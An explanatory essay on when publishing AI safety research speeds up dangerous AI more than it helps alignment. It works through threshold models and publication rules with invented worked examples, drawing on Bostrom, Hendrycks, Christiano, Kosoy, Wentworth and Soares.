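# When publishing AI safety research helps or harms: threshold models of the race between capabilities and alignment

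## The choice a safety researcher faces before publishing

AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals their developers never intended. Researchers publish much of it as papers, code and blog posts, and anyone can use it, including companies trying to build more powerful systems. But a result that helps make AI safe may also help make it powerful, and if dangerous AI then arrives sooner, researchers have less time to finish the safety work.

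Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) follow instructions more reliably. The method makes the model safer, because a chatbot that a company has told never to give out customers' addresses now refuses when a user tries to talk it round. It also makes the model a better product, because the model keeps to the format a customer asked for and doesn't drop half of a long request. The researcher has drafted a paper on the method and must decide what to do with the draft.

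In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to work out which of several conflicting instructions has priority. The training data contained no safety examples, but the models still did better on tests of jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and prompt injection (hiding commands in text that the model reads). They also kept their general reasoning ability. The only decline on the safety tests was a slightly lower score on harmless prompts. The researchers explain the improvement by saying that safety is a special case of conflict between instructions.

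A similar project, *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), shows the commercial value of such research more plainly. It tested its method on safety, rule-following, tool use and ordinary tasks. One task, picking the verbs out of a text, has very little to do with safety. When the input also held a conflicting instruction, the scores of Qwen models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) that hadn't received the training fell almost to zero, and one version of the training raised them to 19.7. That is still poor, but any firm that sells document-processing software would want the improvement whether or not it cared about safety.

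### Why one result can count as both

In this debate, capability research means work that extends what AI systems can do, including better chips as well as better training methods. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines alignment research as work that makes AI systems themselves less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. It distinguishes this from other safety research, such as work on withstanding attacks or detecting misuse. People who argue about publication mostly use "alignment" more loosely, for any research that makes the eventual AI safer, and the threshold models require that looser sense. A capability spillover, which some writers call a "capabilities externality", is capability progress caused by research done for safety.

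Part of the difficulty is that "capability" can mean either the range of things a system is able to do or how well people get what they want from it. Under the first meaning, the researcher can fairly argue that the new method adds little, since the model already had the skills and merely applied them unreliably. Under the second, alignment and capability overlap by definition, because a model that does what people ask is both better aligned with them and more useful to them.

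Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own safety papers. It asks whether the work advances general capabilities, and lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as examples, so the researcher with the instruction-following method would have to answer yes. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which is about reading and steering a model's internal states, argues in its sheet that the method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) is about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. It concedes that better reward modelling could make leading systems more capable and hasten existential risk, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's long-term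 potential, but expresses the hope that better RLHF would help with hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research.

These are self-assessments by people with an interest in publishing, and they show how researchers think about spillover but don't measure its size. Looking at who did the work doesn't help much either, because *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that research from safety teams often gets the safety label by default.

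### The arrival date, the work done by then, and the outcome

Even if the researcher accepts that the paper has some spillover, publishing it would not necessarily do harm. Judging the harm requires distinguishing three quantities. The first is the arrival date, when somebody builds transformative or dangerous AI ("timelines" are beliefs about that date). The second is the amount of alignment work the world has done by then. The third is the chance of a good outcome, which is presumably what people ultimately care about.

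These can move in different directions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that AI will arrive in ten years if the researcher publishes nothing, and that the rest of the field does 10 units of alignment work a year. The field will have done 100 units by then, which gives a 50% chance of a good outcome. Each extra unit raises that chance by half a percentage point, and each missing unit lowers it by the same amount. If publishing the paper makes AI arrive six months sooner, the field loses the 5 units it would have done in those months but gains whatever the paper contributes.

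| | Arrival | Alignment work by arrival | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 10 years | 100 units | 50% |
| The paper adds 12 units | 9.5 years | 95 + 12 = 107 units | 53.5% |
| The paper adds 3 units | 9.5 years | 95 + 3 = 98 units | 49% |

The paper speeds up dangerous AI, but it is still worth publishing if it contributes 12 units of alignment progress. If it contributes only 3, publishing it does net harm, even though the progress is real and honestly labelled. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the arrival date of dangerous AI alone.

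The table assumes that more alignment work always means a better chance, which can also be false. A house-cleaning robot that sometimes injures a baby will not sell. If safety researchers fix that fault, the robot sells, and its maker has the money and confidence to build a more powerful one. Whether this is good depends a lot on how AI systems fail. If failures get worse gradually as capability grows, researchers learn something about the next problem from each fix, and each fix reduces the harm. If systems behave well up to some level of capability and then fail catastrophically, the early fixes may mostly have made an unsafe product line look safe. The world would then have done more alignment work by the arrival date but have a worse chance. The kind of work also matters, because some research has to proceed in sequence, and extra people cannot make up for lost years.

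Delaying the arrival date does not guarantee safety either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models separately when a laboratory reaches each milestone, how much it has learned about safety, and how much risk it has run. An extra month of research protects all later development, but the laboratory keeps running risks during that month, so the delay helps only if the protection outweighs the added exposure.

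### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) that the order of inventions matters more than their speed. He argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology, and that with some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be terminal. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines and protective gear should come before biological weapons. He counted a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, except in the hands of a responsible country. In its original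 form, the principle did not treat an earlier arrival of advanced AI as bad in itself. Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with the other risks.

None of the technology bans Sandberg reviews in *Differential Technology Development* was completely effective, and they tended to fail where the technology was cheap, easy to spread and in high demand. But the order in which technologies arrive is often accidental. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the New World might have escaped its great epidemics if they had come first. Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, apply the same idea to synthetic biology and AI. They say that in practice it requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change its timing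 relative to others, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

This advice is useful but incomplete for the researcher with the draft paper. The instruction-following method is both a protective technology and a dangerous one, and the principle provides no way to weigh the protection against the danger.

### Information hazards

The other idea people bring to the decision, also from Bostrom, is the information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. Several of its categories fit the case. The researcher's code would be a data hazard if the specific details created the risk. The idea of the method alone could be an idea hazard, because a competent laboratory may need only the idea, or only the news that somebody has made it work. If the method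 was already in the literature but unnoticed, a prominent paper about it could be an attention hazard. Capability spillover is probably closest to a "development hazard", Bostrom's term for the broader case in which progress in a field gives people new powers with bad consequences, even when no particular enemy is waiting to use them.

People have since stretched the term. *What are information hazards?*, a February 2020 explainer from Convergence Analysis, stresses that a hazard is a risk, not a certain harm, and that "potential information hazard" may be a better term when there is no specific reason to expect harm. Otherwise the label would fit all of biology and most of machine learning.

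A researcher who identifies a finding as an information hazard must still decide what to do about it. Bostrom thought that the best response is often to do nothing, since the benefits of knowledge can far exceed the risk. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it, and that restrictions on information have often served the people who imposed them.

### What the researcher can do with the result

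Instead of publishing in full, the researcher can withhold the result, which avoids the spillover to capabilities but deprives other alignment researchers of the method. How much time this gains depends on replaceability, or how soon others would have found the same thing anyway. The researcher can also share the result privately with colleagues who would use it for safety work, accepting some risk of a leak, or delay publication, for instance until the method no longer gives anyone an advantage.

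Researchers can also publish only part of their work. The sheet attached to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems for contradictions in their answers, includes the statement "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." For the instruction-following method, researchers might release the tests and scores without the training recipe. This would hold back less than it seems to if a competent laboratory could reproduce the method from the idea alone. Researchers can also choose how much to publicize a paper, since a public paper may have very few readers. How well any of these limits works depends on who would use the result.

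In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked her colleagues to work out a common policy on which results to publish, what to do with the rest, whom to ask for advice, and how narrowly to share a dangerous result. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to solve this alone, and as far as she knew, organisations did not share whatever internal rules they had. She did not claim to have the answers, but she suggested that a result that shortened timelines might still be good to publish if it improved the distribution of outcomes. She also thought people should usually not start work that they could not publish, although the implications sometimes become clear only later. She expected secrecy to make more sense near the end, when a single group might be able to build safe AI by itself, than in the long middle period, when a group needs everybody's results.

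The replies showed that the field was far from agreement. One commenter doubted that any policy could anticipate new discoveries, and suggested talking to a few senior people before each decision so that the person with the laxest standards would not decide for everybody. Another objected to alignment researchers agreeing among themselves on what to withhold without consulting the wider machine-learning community. Kosoy answered that she wanted to withhold things from exactly that wider AI community. Conjecture, an AI safety company, later published its own internal policy, with feedback from Kosoy and others, and remarked that very few people had tried to turn the discussion into rules that an organisation could follow.

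In the most influential reply on spillover, a short one, a commenter assumed that capabilities and alignment are simple quantities that research adds to, that each has a threshold, and that the outcome depends on which threshold the world reaches first. The commenter derived a rule that compares a paper's mix of alignment and capability progress with the mix in all future research. Kosoy agreed that the rule followed from its assumptions, but gave two cases in which it fails.

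## The two-threshold model and its publication rule

The reply to Kosoy is only a few lines long, and a comment under a later post on privacy in alignment research expresses the same idea in symbols. In both, the outcome depends only on which threshold the world reaches first, not on who builds the AI or whether the alignment work was barely sufficient or far ahead.

The model has five quantities:

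- The capability threshold, C, is the amount of further capability research after which somebody builds transformative or dangerous AI.
- The alignment threshold, A, is the amount of further alignment research needed for that AI to be safe.
- The background ratio, R, is the alignment progress that the rest of the world makes per unit of capability progress.
- The paper's contribution is a units of alignment progress and c units of capability progress.

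Both thresholds are measured from today, so the calculation excludes work already published. The units are arbitrary as long as they stay the same throughout. For instance, a unit of capability could be one hundredth of the remaining distance to dangerous AI, and a unit of alignment could be what the whole alignment field does in a year.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose first that the researcher doesn't publish. The rest of the world then has to produce all C units of capability progress itself, and in doing so it produces R × C units of alignment progress. The AI is safe if R × C is at least A.

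If the researcher does publish, the paper supplies c of the capability units and the rest of the world has to produce only C − c. Its alignment work by the arrival date falls to R(C − c), and the paper adds a. The total is

R(C − c) + a = RC + (a − Rc).

So the paper changes the stock of alignment work at arrival by a − Rc. The term Rc is the cost of publishing: the alignment work that everybody else would have done in the time the paper removes. Publication helps when a is larger than Rc, or, dividing by c,

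a/c > R.

A paper with no capability spillover passes if it has any alignment value. Any other paper passes if its mix of alignment and capability is better than the world's mix.

The rule can also be put in terms of time. If the rest of the world works at a steady pace, a paper is worth publishing when it saves the alignment field more weeks of work than it takes off the time remaining.

Neither A nor C appears in the rule. This is most of its appeal, because nobody knows how much research either threshold requires, and the researcher needs only a decent guess at a, c and R. (Other rules follow if people are surer of the thresholds than of what future research will look like.)

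The model also implies that an average piece of research is neither good nor bad. If a paper has the same mix of alignment and capabilities work as the world's research, a equals Rc and the two effects cancel. AI arrives sooner, with the same amount of alignment work done. The intuition in the reply to Kosoy is that if hearing of one more AI paper is no reason to feel better or worse about the future, then an average paper just makes everything happen sooner.

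The derivation assumes that progress is additive, so a paper's a and c don't depend on what else researchers discover. The commenter who put the model into symbols calls this assumption dubious. It would roughly hold if reaching each threshold meant solving many separate problems, and solving one didn't help with the others. It would fail badly if alignment depended on one central insight, because most of the units accumulated before that insight would be worth little.

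In another version of the race, reaching A in time is necessary but not sufficient, because alignment would also have to keep up with the more powerful systems that came later. "Success" in the model would then mean only getting past the first dangerous system.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Let R be 0.1, so the rest of the world makes one unit of alignment progress for every ten of capability progress. Let C be 100, and let the world make 10 units of capability progress a year, so AI arrives in ten years. Nobody knows A, but suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15.

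Without the paper, the world will have done 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of alignment work when AI arrives. The chance of success is 50%, because A is below 10 in half of the possible cases. We can compare three papers that each add one unit of capability but differ in their alignment value.

| Paper | Alignment work at arrival | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% |
| c = 1, a = 0.2 | 9.9 + 0.2 = 10.1 | 51% |
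| c = 1, a = 0.1 | 9.9 + 0.1 = 10 | 50% |
| c = 1, a = 0.05 | 9.9 + 0.05 = 9.95 | 49.5% |

All three papers bring the arrival date forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, in which the alignment field would have done 0.1 units of work. The paper with a = 0.2 contributes about ten weeks of the field's work, so publishing it helps. The paper with a = 0.05 contributes less than three weeks, so publishing it does harm.

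The helpful paper contains five times as much capability progress as alignment progress. Publishing it still helps in the model because its ratio of alignment to capability progress is 0.2, which is above the threshold R, here 0.1. Many people would at first want to reject the paper because they think safety research should do more for safety than for capability, which means requiring a ratio above 1. But 1 has no special meaning in the model, since changing the unit of alignment or capability changes every ratio, including R.

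### Why only close races matter

Publishing the paper with a = 0.2 changes the outcome in one case out of a hundred, when A lies between 10 and 10.1. In every other case, it only makes the outcome come five weeks earlier. For example, the world succeeds with or without the paper if A is 7, and fails either way if A is 13.

This gives a general formula for a small paper. The change in the chance of success is approximately

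(a − Rc) × (the probability density at the break-even point).

The break-even point is where the alignment work at arrival is exactly enough (A = RC). The density there is the probability per unit of alignment work near that point. In the example, A is spread evenly over ten units, so the density is 0.1 per unit. The helpful paper adds 0.1 units, which gives the one percentage point (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If C is also uncertain, the same formula holds with the density of the margin, RC − A, at zero.

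The density depends a great deal on what people believe about the problem. Suppose they narrowed A down to between 9 and 11. The density would be five times as high, and the same paper would raise the chance of success by five points. If they learned instead that A lay between 20 and 30, the density at 10 would be zero and the paper would achieve nothing. The same would be true if A lay between 1 and 5, because the world would be safe anyway. In general the world fails comfortably when R is far below the required ratio, A/C, and succeeds comfortably when R is far above it. (The comment with the symbols has these two cases the wrong way round, although its rule for publishing is correct.)

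So a researcher can be right that a paper passes the test and still do almost no good by publishing it. One participant in the discussion correctly objected to the ratio model that improving the ratio of alignment to capability is not enough for survival. If A lay between 20 and 30, and all research from now until arrival had the same mix as the helpful paper, the world would finish with 20 units of alignment work, which is enough only in the most favourable case. A researcher can use the rule to judge whether a paper helps or harms, but not whether humanity is anywhere near the point where that would matter.

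The formula also explains why people who agree about a paper's a and c may disagree about how much the publication decision matters. Someone who thinks the race is close should take a small spillover seriously, while someone confident of either success or failure should find most publication decisions unimportant under this model.

### What belongs in the background ratio

R covers all research that moves the world towards the capability threshold, much of which has nothing to do with alignment. Better chips, for instance, bring capability progress and almost no alignment progress, so including them lowers R.

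Suppose that 60 of the example's 100 capability units come from chips, data centres and other capability work, and 40 come from research of the kind published at machine-learning conferences. The world still does 10 units of alignment work. If we count only the conference research, the ratio is 10/40 = 0.25, and the paper with a = 0.2 and c = 1 fails. If we count all capability work, the ratio is 10/100 = 0.1, and the paper passes. The second comparison is the right one for this model because the arrival date depends on total capability progress, whatever its source. An alignment researcher who compares a draft only with other people's papers therefore applies too strict a standard.

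Applied consistently, the rule is very permissive. In the later discussion of privacy, someone inferred that almost anything with any alignment in it is good to publish, but added that they weren't sure this was a good rule of thumb. One reason for doubt is that the bar falls as the rest of the world does less alignment work, so a paper that speeds up AI development is easier to justify in a reckless world. This is partly reasonable, since losing weeks in which people would have done very little alignment work does little harm. But a very low R also makes it more likely that the world is far behind in the race, and in that case publishing does little good either.

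R is also a forecast, because the alignment work lost by publishing is work nobody has done yet. If R is constant, it doesn't matter which weeks the world loses, but if the alignment field is growing, it can matter a lot. Say the field does one unit of work this year and will do three in the final year before arrival. If its growth follows the calendar, because universities train more alignment researchers every year, then publishing the paper removes five weeks from the end of the race, when the field is most productive. The world loses 0.3 units of alignment work, which is more than the paper's a = 0.2, so publishing does harm. If the growth follows capability instead, because people take up alignment work in response to more impressive systems, then publishing also brings that growth forward. The five weeks lost are then weeks at today's slower pace, and the loss of 0.1 units is less than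 a, so publishing does good.

AI systems may do most AI research before the capability threshold, which raises a similar difficulty. If they speed up alignment and capability work by the same factor, R doesn't change, dangerous AI arrives sooner, and alignment stays behind if it was behind before. R would rise if AI assistance helped alignment more, which is possible because capability progress relies heavily on hardware and alignment relies more on ideas. Companies could also assign most of their automated researchers to safety. But they could assign more of their human researchers to safety today and mostly don't. Capability progress also tends to accelerate itself in a way that alignment progress does not.

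The background ratio matters less for recruiting than for publishing. One participant argued for drawing capability researchers into alignment even if nobody could persuade them to stop their capability work. As long as that work didn't speed up, their alignment results would come on top of what they would have produced anyway. In the model, such a recruit adds to a without changing c, so the effect is positive whatever R is. The argument doesn't apply to publishing a finished draft, because withholding the draft would keep its capability progress from the world, at least for a while.

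### Ratio or difference

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the X-Risk Sheet, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, disagreed about how to use such quantities. Hendrycks called the ratio of safety to capabilities the "criterion of rightness" for safety work. In practice he recommended the simpler policy of avoiding work that advances general capabilities, even when researchers hope the advances will reduce risk later.

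Christiano replied that he thought ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress were better than one unit of safety progress with none, even though the ratio of safety to capability progress is 10 in the first case and infinite in the second. A unit here is whatever takes a similar amount of labour to discover. He proposed judging work by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is the exchange rate between the two.

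The two-threshold model supports both of them on different points. The sign of a − Rc depends only on whether a/c is above or below R, so the ratio correctly separates helpful papers from harmful ones. But the size of the effect is a − Rc itself. Four invented projects, using the same R, C and A as before, show how much a ranking by a/c can differ from a ranking by a − Rc.

| Project | a | c | a/c | a − Rc | Chance of success | AI arrives sooner by |
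|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.05 | 0 | infinite | +0.05 | 50.5% | 0 weeks |
| Oversight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 54% | 5 weeks |
| Large-scale training | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | +0.1 | 51% | 47 weeks |
| Reliability | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | −0.2 | 48% | 62 weeks |

The theory project ranks first by ratio but third by its effect on the outcome, where the oversight project is eight times as valuable. A policy of avoiding all spillover would rule out every project except the theory project, including two that improve the chance of success.

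Ranking by ratio would make sense if the field had agreed on a fixed limit for capability progress and wanted as much alignment progress as possible within it. Usually the main constraint is researchers' time, and then it makes more sense to rank by the difference, a − Rc, per month of work.

The model also gives a value for Christiano's X, which he left open. X is R if acceleration is measured in units of capability, and if it is measured in years, X is the amount of alignment work the world does in a year, which is one unit in the example. People might still prefer another value for reasons outside the model. Somebody who hopes governments will use extra time to regulate AI should choose a larger X, and somebody who shares Bostrom's early view that superintelligence could help with other dangers might choose a smaller one.

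Hendrycks's policy can still be defended. To use the difference, a researcher has to estimate a, c and R, and researchers who want to publish have a motive to overestimate a. In the table, the large-scale training project narrowly passes and brings dangerous AI almost eleven months closer. If its true alignment value were 0.8 instead of 1, it would do harm. The oversight project would still pass with a much larger error. A flat rule against spillover gives up some good projects to avoid the risk of such errors, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common large spillovers are.

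Christiano thought they were rare. He estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra tenth doing capability work might add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters so much. In the model, if those safety researchers did all the world's alignment work, they would produce all RC units of alignment but less than a hundredth of C in capability. Their average ratio would then be more than a hundred times R, and a typical safety paper would pass easily. Christiano called his estimate a rough argument from first principles and said that people should look at the facts of each case. A few papers could also account for most of the spillover, and those would be the ones worth debating.

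Christiano had more sympathy for caution when researchers build larger models to study their safety problems sooner. The spillover is greater because improving capabilities is part of the plan. The alignment value is also easy to overestimate, because much of what the first researchers to study a larger model find is easy to find, and others could find it later. In the model, *a* should include only what the world would not otherwise have known by the arrival date. If AI is ten years away, a discovery that somebody else would make next year has an *a* close to zero. But he argued that the same reasoning doesn't support avoiding spillover forever, because then nobody would ever do the easy and useful work in many areas.

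Some projects can be divided, which often avoids the dilemma. Hendrycks, for example, split truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the system actually believes). He counted calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. Under the model, this sort of separation is useful because every part of a project should pass the test by itself. Suppose the large-scale training project consists of one part with a = 0.9 and c = 2 and another with a = 0.1 and c = 7. Publishing both parts raises the chance of success by one point, while publishing only the first raises it by seven.

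They also disagreed about what belongs in c. Christiano argued that work on robustness (making systems behave well on unusual or hostile inputs) and honesty has large spillovers, because unreliability and confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many products. Hendrycks answered that making a system more valuable is different from making it more capable in general. He accepted that safer systems sell better and that this could hasten the danger, but thought the effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. He added that worrying about every such effect would also count against warning people about AI, since warnings draw attention and perhaps investment to it.

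In the two-threshold model, c has to include everything that brings the capability threshold closer, even indirectly, as when the house-cleaning robot's sales paid for a more powerful successor. An honesty method that only made a chatbot fit to sell could therefore still have a c above zero. The size of c would depend on how much sooner the next system arrived because of the money.

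## How uncertainty and interdependence change the rule

The test a/c > R is for a researcher who is surer of R than of the thresholds, A and C. A researcher who is surer of the thresholds needs the test a/c > A/C instead. A small paper matters only in a close race, where R is almost equal to the required ratio, A/C. A researcher who knows R can therefore weight a lost unit of capability work by R. A researcher who knows A and C but not R has to weight it by A/C, because R must be about that size in any world where the paper matters.

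### Known thresholds, unknown background ratio

Suppose people know both thresholds but not R. Without the paper, the rest of the world needs a ratio of at least A/C for the AI to be safe. With the paper, it needs a ratio of at least (A − a)/(C − c). The paper helps if it lowers this requirement:

(A − a)/(C − c) < A/C.

Multiplying out gives AC − aC < AC − Ac, so aC has to be larger than Ac, or

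a/c > A/C.

We can also write this as a/A > c/C, which means that the paper must complete a larger fraction of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capability work. A participant in the discussion of privacy proposed this test as a better heuristic than comparing a paper with average research. The test gives the number 1 a real meaning, since fractions of the remaining work don't depend on the choice of units. The participant thought that the world would be safe if all research passed the test, which is correct, because alignment would then reach 100% first. They also thought that a paper must pass the test to be helpful at all, which is true if people know the thresholds, but not if they know R and are unsure of the thresholds.

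To see how the two tests can disagree, let C be 100 and let R be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The expected ratio is then 0.1, as in the earlier examples. Each paper in the table adds one unit of capability.

| A | A/C | Paper's a | Chance of success without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 25% | 25.3% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 25% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 75% | 75.2% |
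| 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 75% | 74.9% |

The paper with a = 0.12 has a better mix than the world's expected research and still does harm. When A is 15, the world succeeds only if R is at least 0.15, so the paper could change the outcome only in worlds where the alignment field is more productive than expected. In those worlds, the time that the paper removes is worth more. When A is 5, a paper could change the outcome only where the field is less productive than expected, so even one with a below-average mix can be worth publishing.

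### When alignment progress depends on luck

In reply to the original ratio argument, Kosoy raised a different kind of uncertainty. She suggested treating the world's research output as a random walk, a quantity that moves in chance steps around an average direction. She argued that if the average direction leads to failure, moving further along it does harm because it reduces the chance of succeeding by luck.

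Kosoy gave no formula, and the calculation below is neither hers nor the other commenters'. It assumes that each unit of capability progress brings R units of alignment progress on average, plus or minus a chance amount with variance σ², and that the chance amounts are independent. Over C units of capability work, the alignment total then has a mean of RC, a variance of σ²C and a standard deviation of σ√C. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the chance of success depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above the threshold:

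z = (RC − A)/(σ√C).

Publishing the paper adds a and leaves the world C − c units of capability work to do:

z′ = (R(C − c) + a − A)/(σ√(C − c)).

The numerator changes by a − Rc, as in the basic model. The denominator shrinks by a fraction of about c/2C if the paper is small, which has the same effect as adding (RC − A) × c/2C to the numerator. Publication therefore helps if

a − Rc + (R − A/C) × c/2 > 0,

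which simplifies to

a/c > (R + A/C)/2.

The break-even ratio is midway between R and A/C. If the world is on course to fail, A/C is above R, so a paper with an exactly average mix falls below the break-even ratio and does harm. If the world is on course to succeed, the same paper helps.

Suppose a large project has an average mix of capabilities and alignment, with c = 10 and a = 1, and that R = 0.1, C = 100 and σ = 0.5. The expected alignment total at arrival is 10 whether or not anyone publishes the project, but publication reduces the standard deviation from 5 to about 4.7.

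| Alignment threshold | Chance of success without the project | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| A = 15 | 15.9% | 14.6% |
| A = 5 | 84.1% | 85.4% |

When A is 15, success requires 5 units more than expected, so it depends on a run of good luck in the research. The project replaces a tenth of that uncertain research with a fixed result, which leaves less room for such a run. When A is 5, only a run of bad luck can cause failure, and the shorter stretch of uncertain research leaves less room for that too.

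The three tests differ in how much of the uncertainty would disappear if less research remained. Publishing doesn't reduce uncertainty about where the thresholds are. It does reduce the uncertainty due to luck, which grows with the square root of the remaining work. If R is unknown, the spread of outcomes is proportional to the remaining work, because the same error in R affects every unit of work.

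| Main source of uncertainty | Break-even a/c | If R = 0.1 and A/C = 0.15 | If R = 0.1 and A/C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thresholds | R | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Luck in research | midway | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| The value of R | A/C | 0.15 | 0.05 |

People are presumably unsure about all of these. If the uncertainties are independent and roughly normal, the break-even ratio is an average of the three, weighted by how much each contributes to the total variance (R and A/C are now best estimates). For someone who attributes half the variance to the thresholds and a quarter to each of the others, the break-even ratio in the pessimistic case is about 0.119.

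Pessimists should therefore require a better mix than the world's average, and optimists can accept a slightly worse one. This adjustment matters for papers near the threshold, but it may not change the answer for most. On Christiano's rough estimate of spillovers, a typical safety paper has a ratio more than a hundred times R, so it would pass all three tests even if the required ratio were ten times R.

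### A researcher with a series of papers

Kosoy's other objection is that researchers rarely decide about only one result. A researcher might produce a result every year, nearly always with a far better mix of alignment and capabilities progress than the rest of the world's. One year, the mix is only barely better. Under the simple rule, the researcher should publish that result, but Kosoy pointed out that it is better to hold it back, because bringing dangerous AI closer also prevents some of the researcher's own later work.

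An example with invented numbers shows this. The rest of the world produces 10 units of capability and 1 of alignment a year, so R is 0.1. An unusually productive research group adds 1 unit of each, bringing the yearly totals to 11 and 2. The group now has an extra result with c = 1 and a = 0.15. Its ratio of alignment to capability is 0.15, which passes the threshold of 0.1 set by the rest of the world. But one unit of capability progress now takes away an eleventh of a year, in which everyone, including the group, would have produced 2/11, or about 0.18, units of alignment. Publishing the result therefore loses more alignment progress than the 0.15 units it adds.

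Kosoy noted that the simple rule still works if a group counts its own research in R, but that this creates a confusing self-reference, since the test for each paper then depends on which of the others pass. If results come at a steady rate, the group can avoid this problem by ranking its kinds of work from the highest a/c to the lowest and adding them to the world's output one at a time, stopping when the next kind would lower the combined ratio. Publishing a result like the extra one every year would lower the combined ratio from 2/11 (0.182) to 2.15/12 (0.179), so the group should leave it out. A group with no better work should publish it, because it would raise the ratio from 0.1 to 1.15/11 (about 0.105).

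The correction is tiny for most individuals, because R already includes everything their colleagues will do and one person's future papers hardly change it. The correction matters for an organisation that does a large share of the world's alignment research, and it makes that organisation's threshold for publishing higher than everyone else's.

### Results that are useful only together

All these rules add up progress from different papers. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who wrote the later post on privacy, doubted that this was good enough. He also made the objection that a better ratio is not enough for survival. He felt that a better version of the model existed, though he didn't know what it was. Another participant asked what someone should picture when assigning a ratio to a piece of research.

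The discussion raised two situations in which progress could be additive, besides a threshold made up of many separate problems. In the first, each piece of research might shorten the wait for a threshold by a certain amount, more or less regardless of what other research exists. In the second, the effects of different pieces might be statistically independent.

Much research is not like this. Suppose R is 0.1 and two researchers each have half of an idea. The table gives two invented pairs of results.

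| | Each result alone | Both together | Verdict on each alone | Verdict on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair useful for alignment | a = 0, c = 1 | a = 1, c = 2 | withhold | publish (0.5) |
| Pair useful for capabilities | a = 0.1, c = 0 | a = 0.2, c = 5 | publish | withhold (0.04) |

If both researchers apply the rule to their own result, they withhold the pair that would have helped and publish the pair that does harm. This happens even though neither misjudges their own paper, because each result's effect depends on whether the other is published.

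A researcher who can't find out whether somebody else will publish the matching half before AI arrives has to guess the probability, p. Half of the alignment pair has an expected a of p and a c of 1, so it's worth publishing if p is above 10%. Half of the capability pair has an a of 0.1 and an expected c of 5p, so it's worth publishing only if p is below 20%. Talking privately to the other researcher would be better than guessing, which is a practical reason for the common policy Kosoy asked for.

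One critic of Wentworth's post described how this could go wrong over a career. An alignment researcher publishes one small result after another, each of doubtful use. Eventually a new insight combines them into something that plainly advances capabilities, and the researcher stops publishing. But by then 95% of the necessary insights are public, and anyone who thinks about them in the right way can supply the rest. Research on the human brain raises a similar problem. A full understanding of the brain would probably be enough to build transformative AI, so each partial finding is a step towards it, even if the finding achieves nothing impressive by itself.

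Wentworth thought the danger was smaller. He guessed that, as long as he released no eye-catching demonstration, publishing 95% of the insights needed for something would cut the average time before strangers built it by perhaps 10%, and publishing all of them would cut it by perhaps 20%. He compared the work to a software library that is 95% complete and has no users. Someone who needs the same function will probably start again from scratch. These are one person's guesses, but if they are right, the last 5% of the insights would have as much effect as the first 95%, and a researcher who withheld only that 5% would avoid half the damage.

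### Alignment work that has to happen in sequence

Progress also isn't additive if some of it takes a fixed number of years however many people help. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment, uses this point to argue against the usual trade. In his toy model, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each and can't be sped up. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, losing two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the world gets all 900 parallel person-years in return.

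In the two-threshold model, that trade would look excellent, because it completes 90% of the alignment work for less than a tenth of the remaining time. But this calculation treats A as one requirement when it is really two, one for labour and one for years. Soares thought that people who defend their work as "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress" are mostly using up scarce years to get labour that was never the bottleneck. He considered close observation of existing systems fairly easy to do in parallel, but theory much less so, because a field may have to replace its basic concepts several times, sometimes with a new generation of researchers each time.

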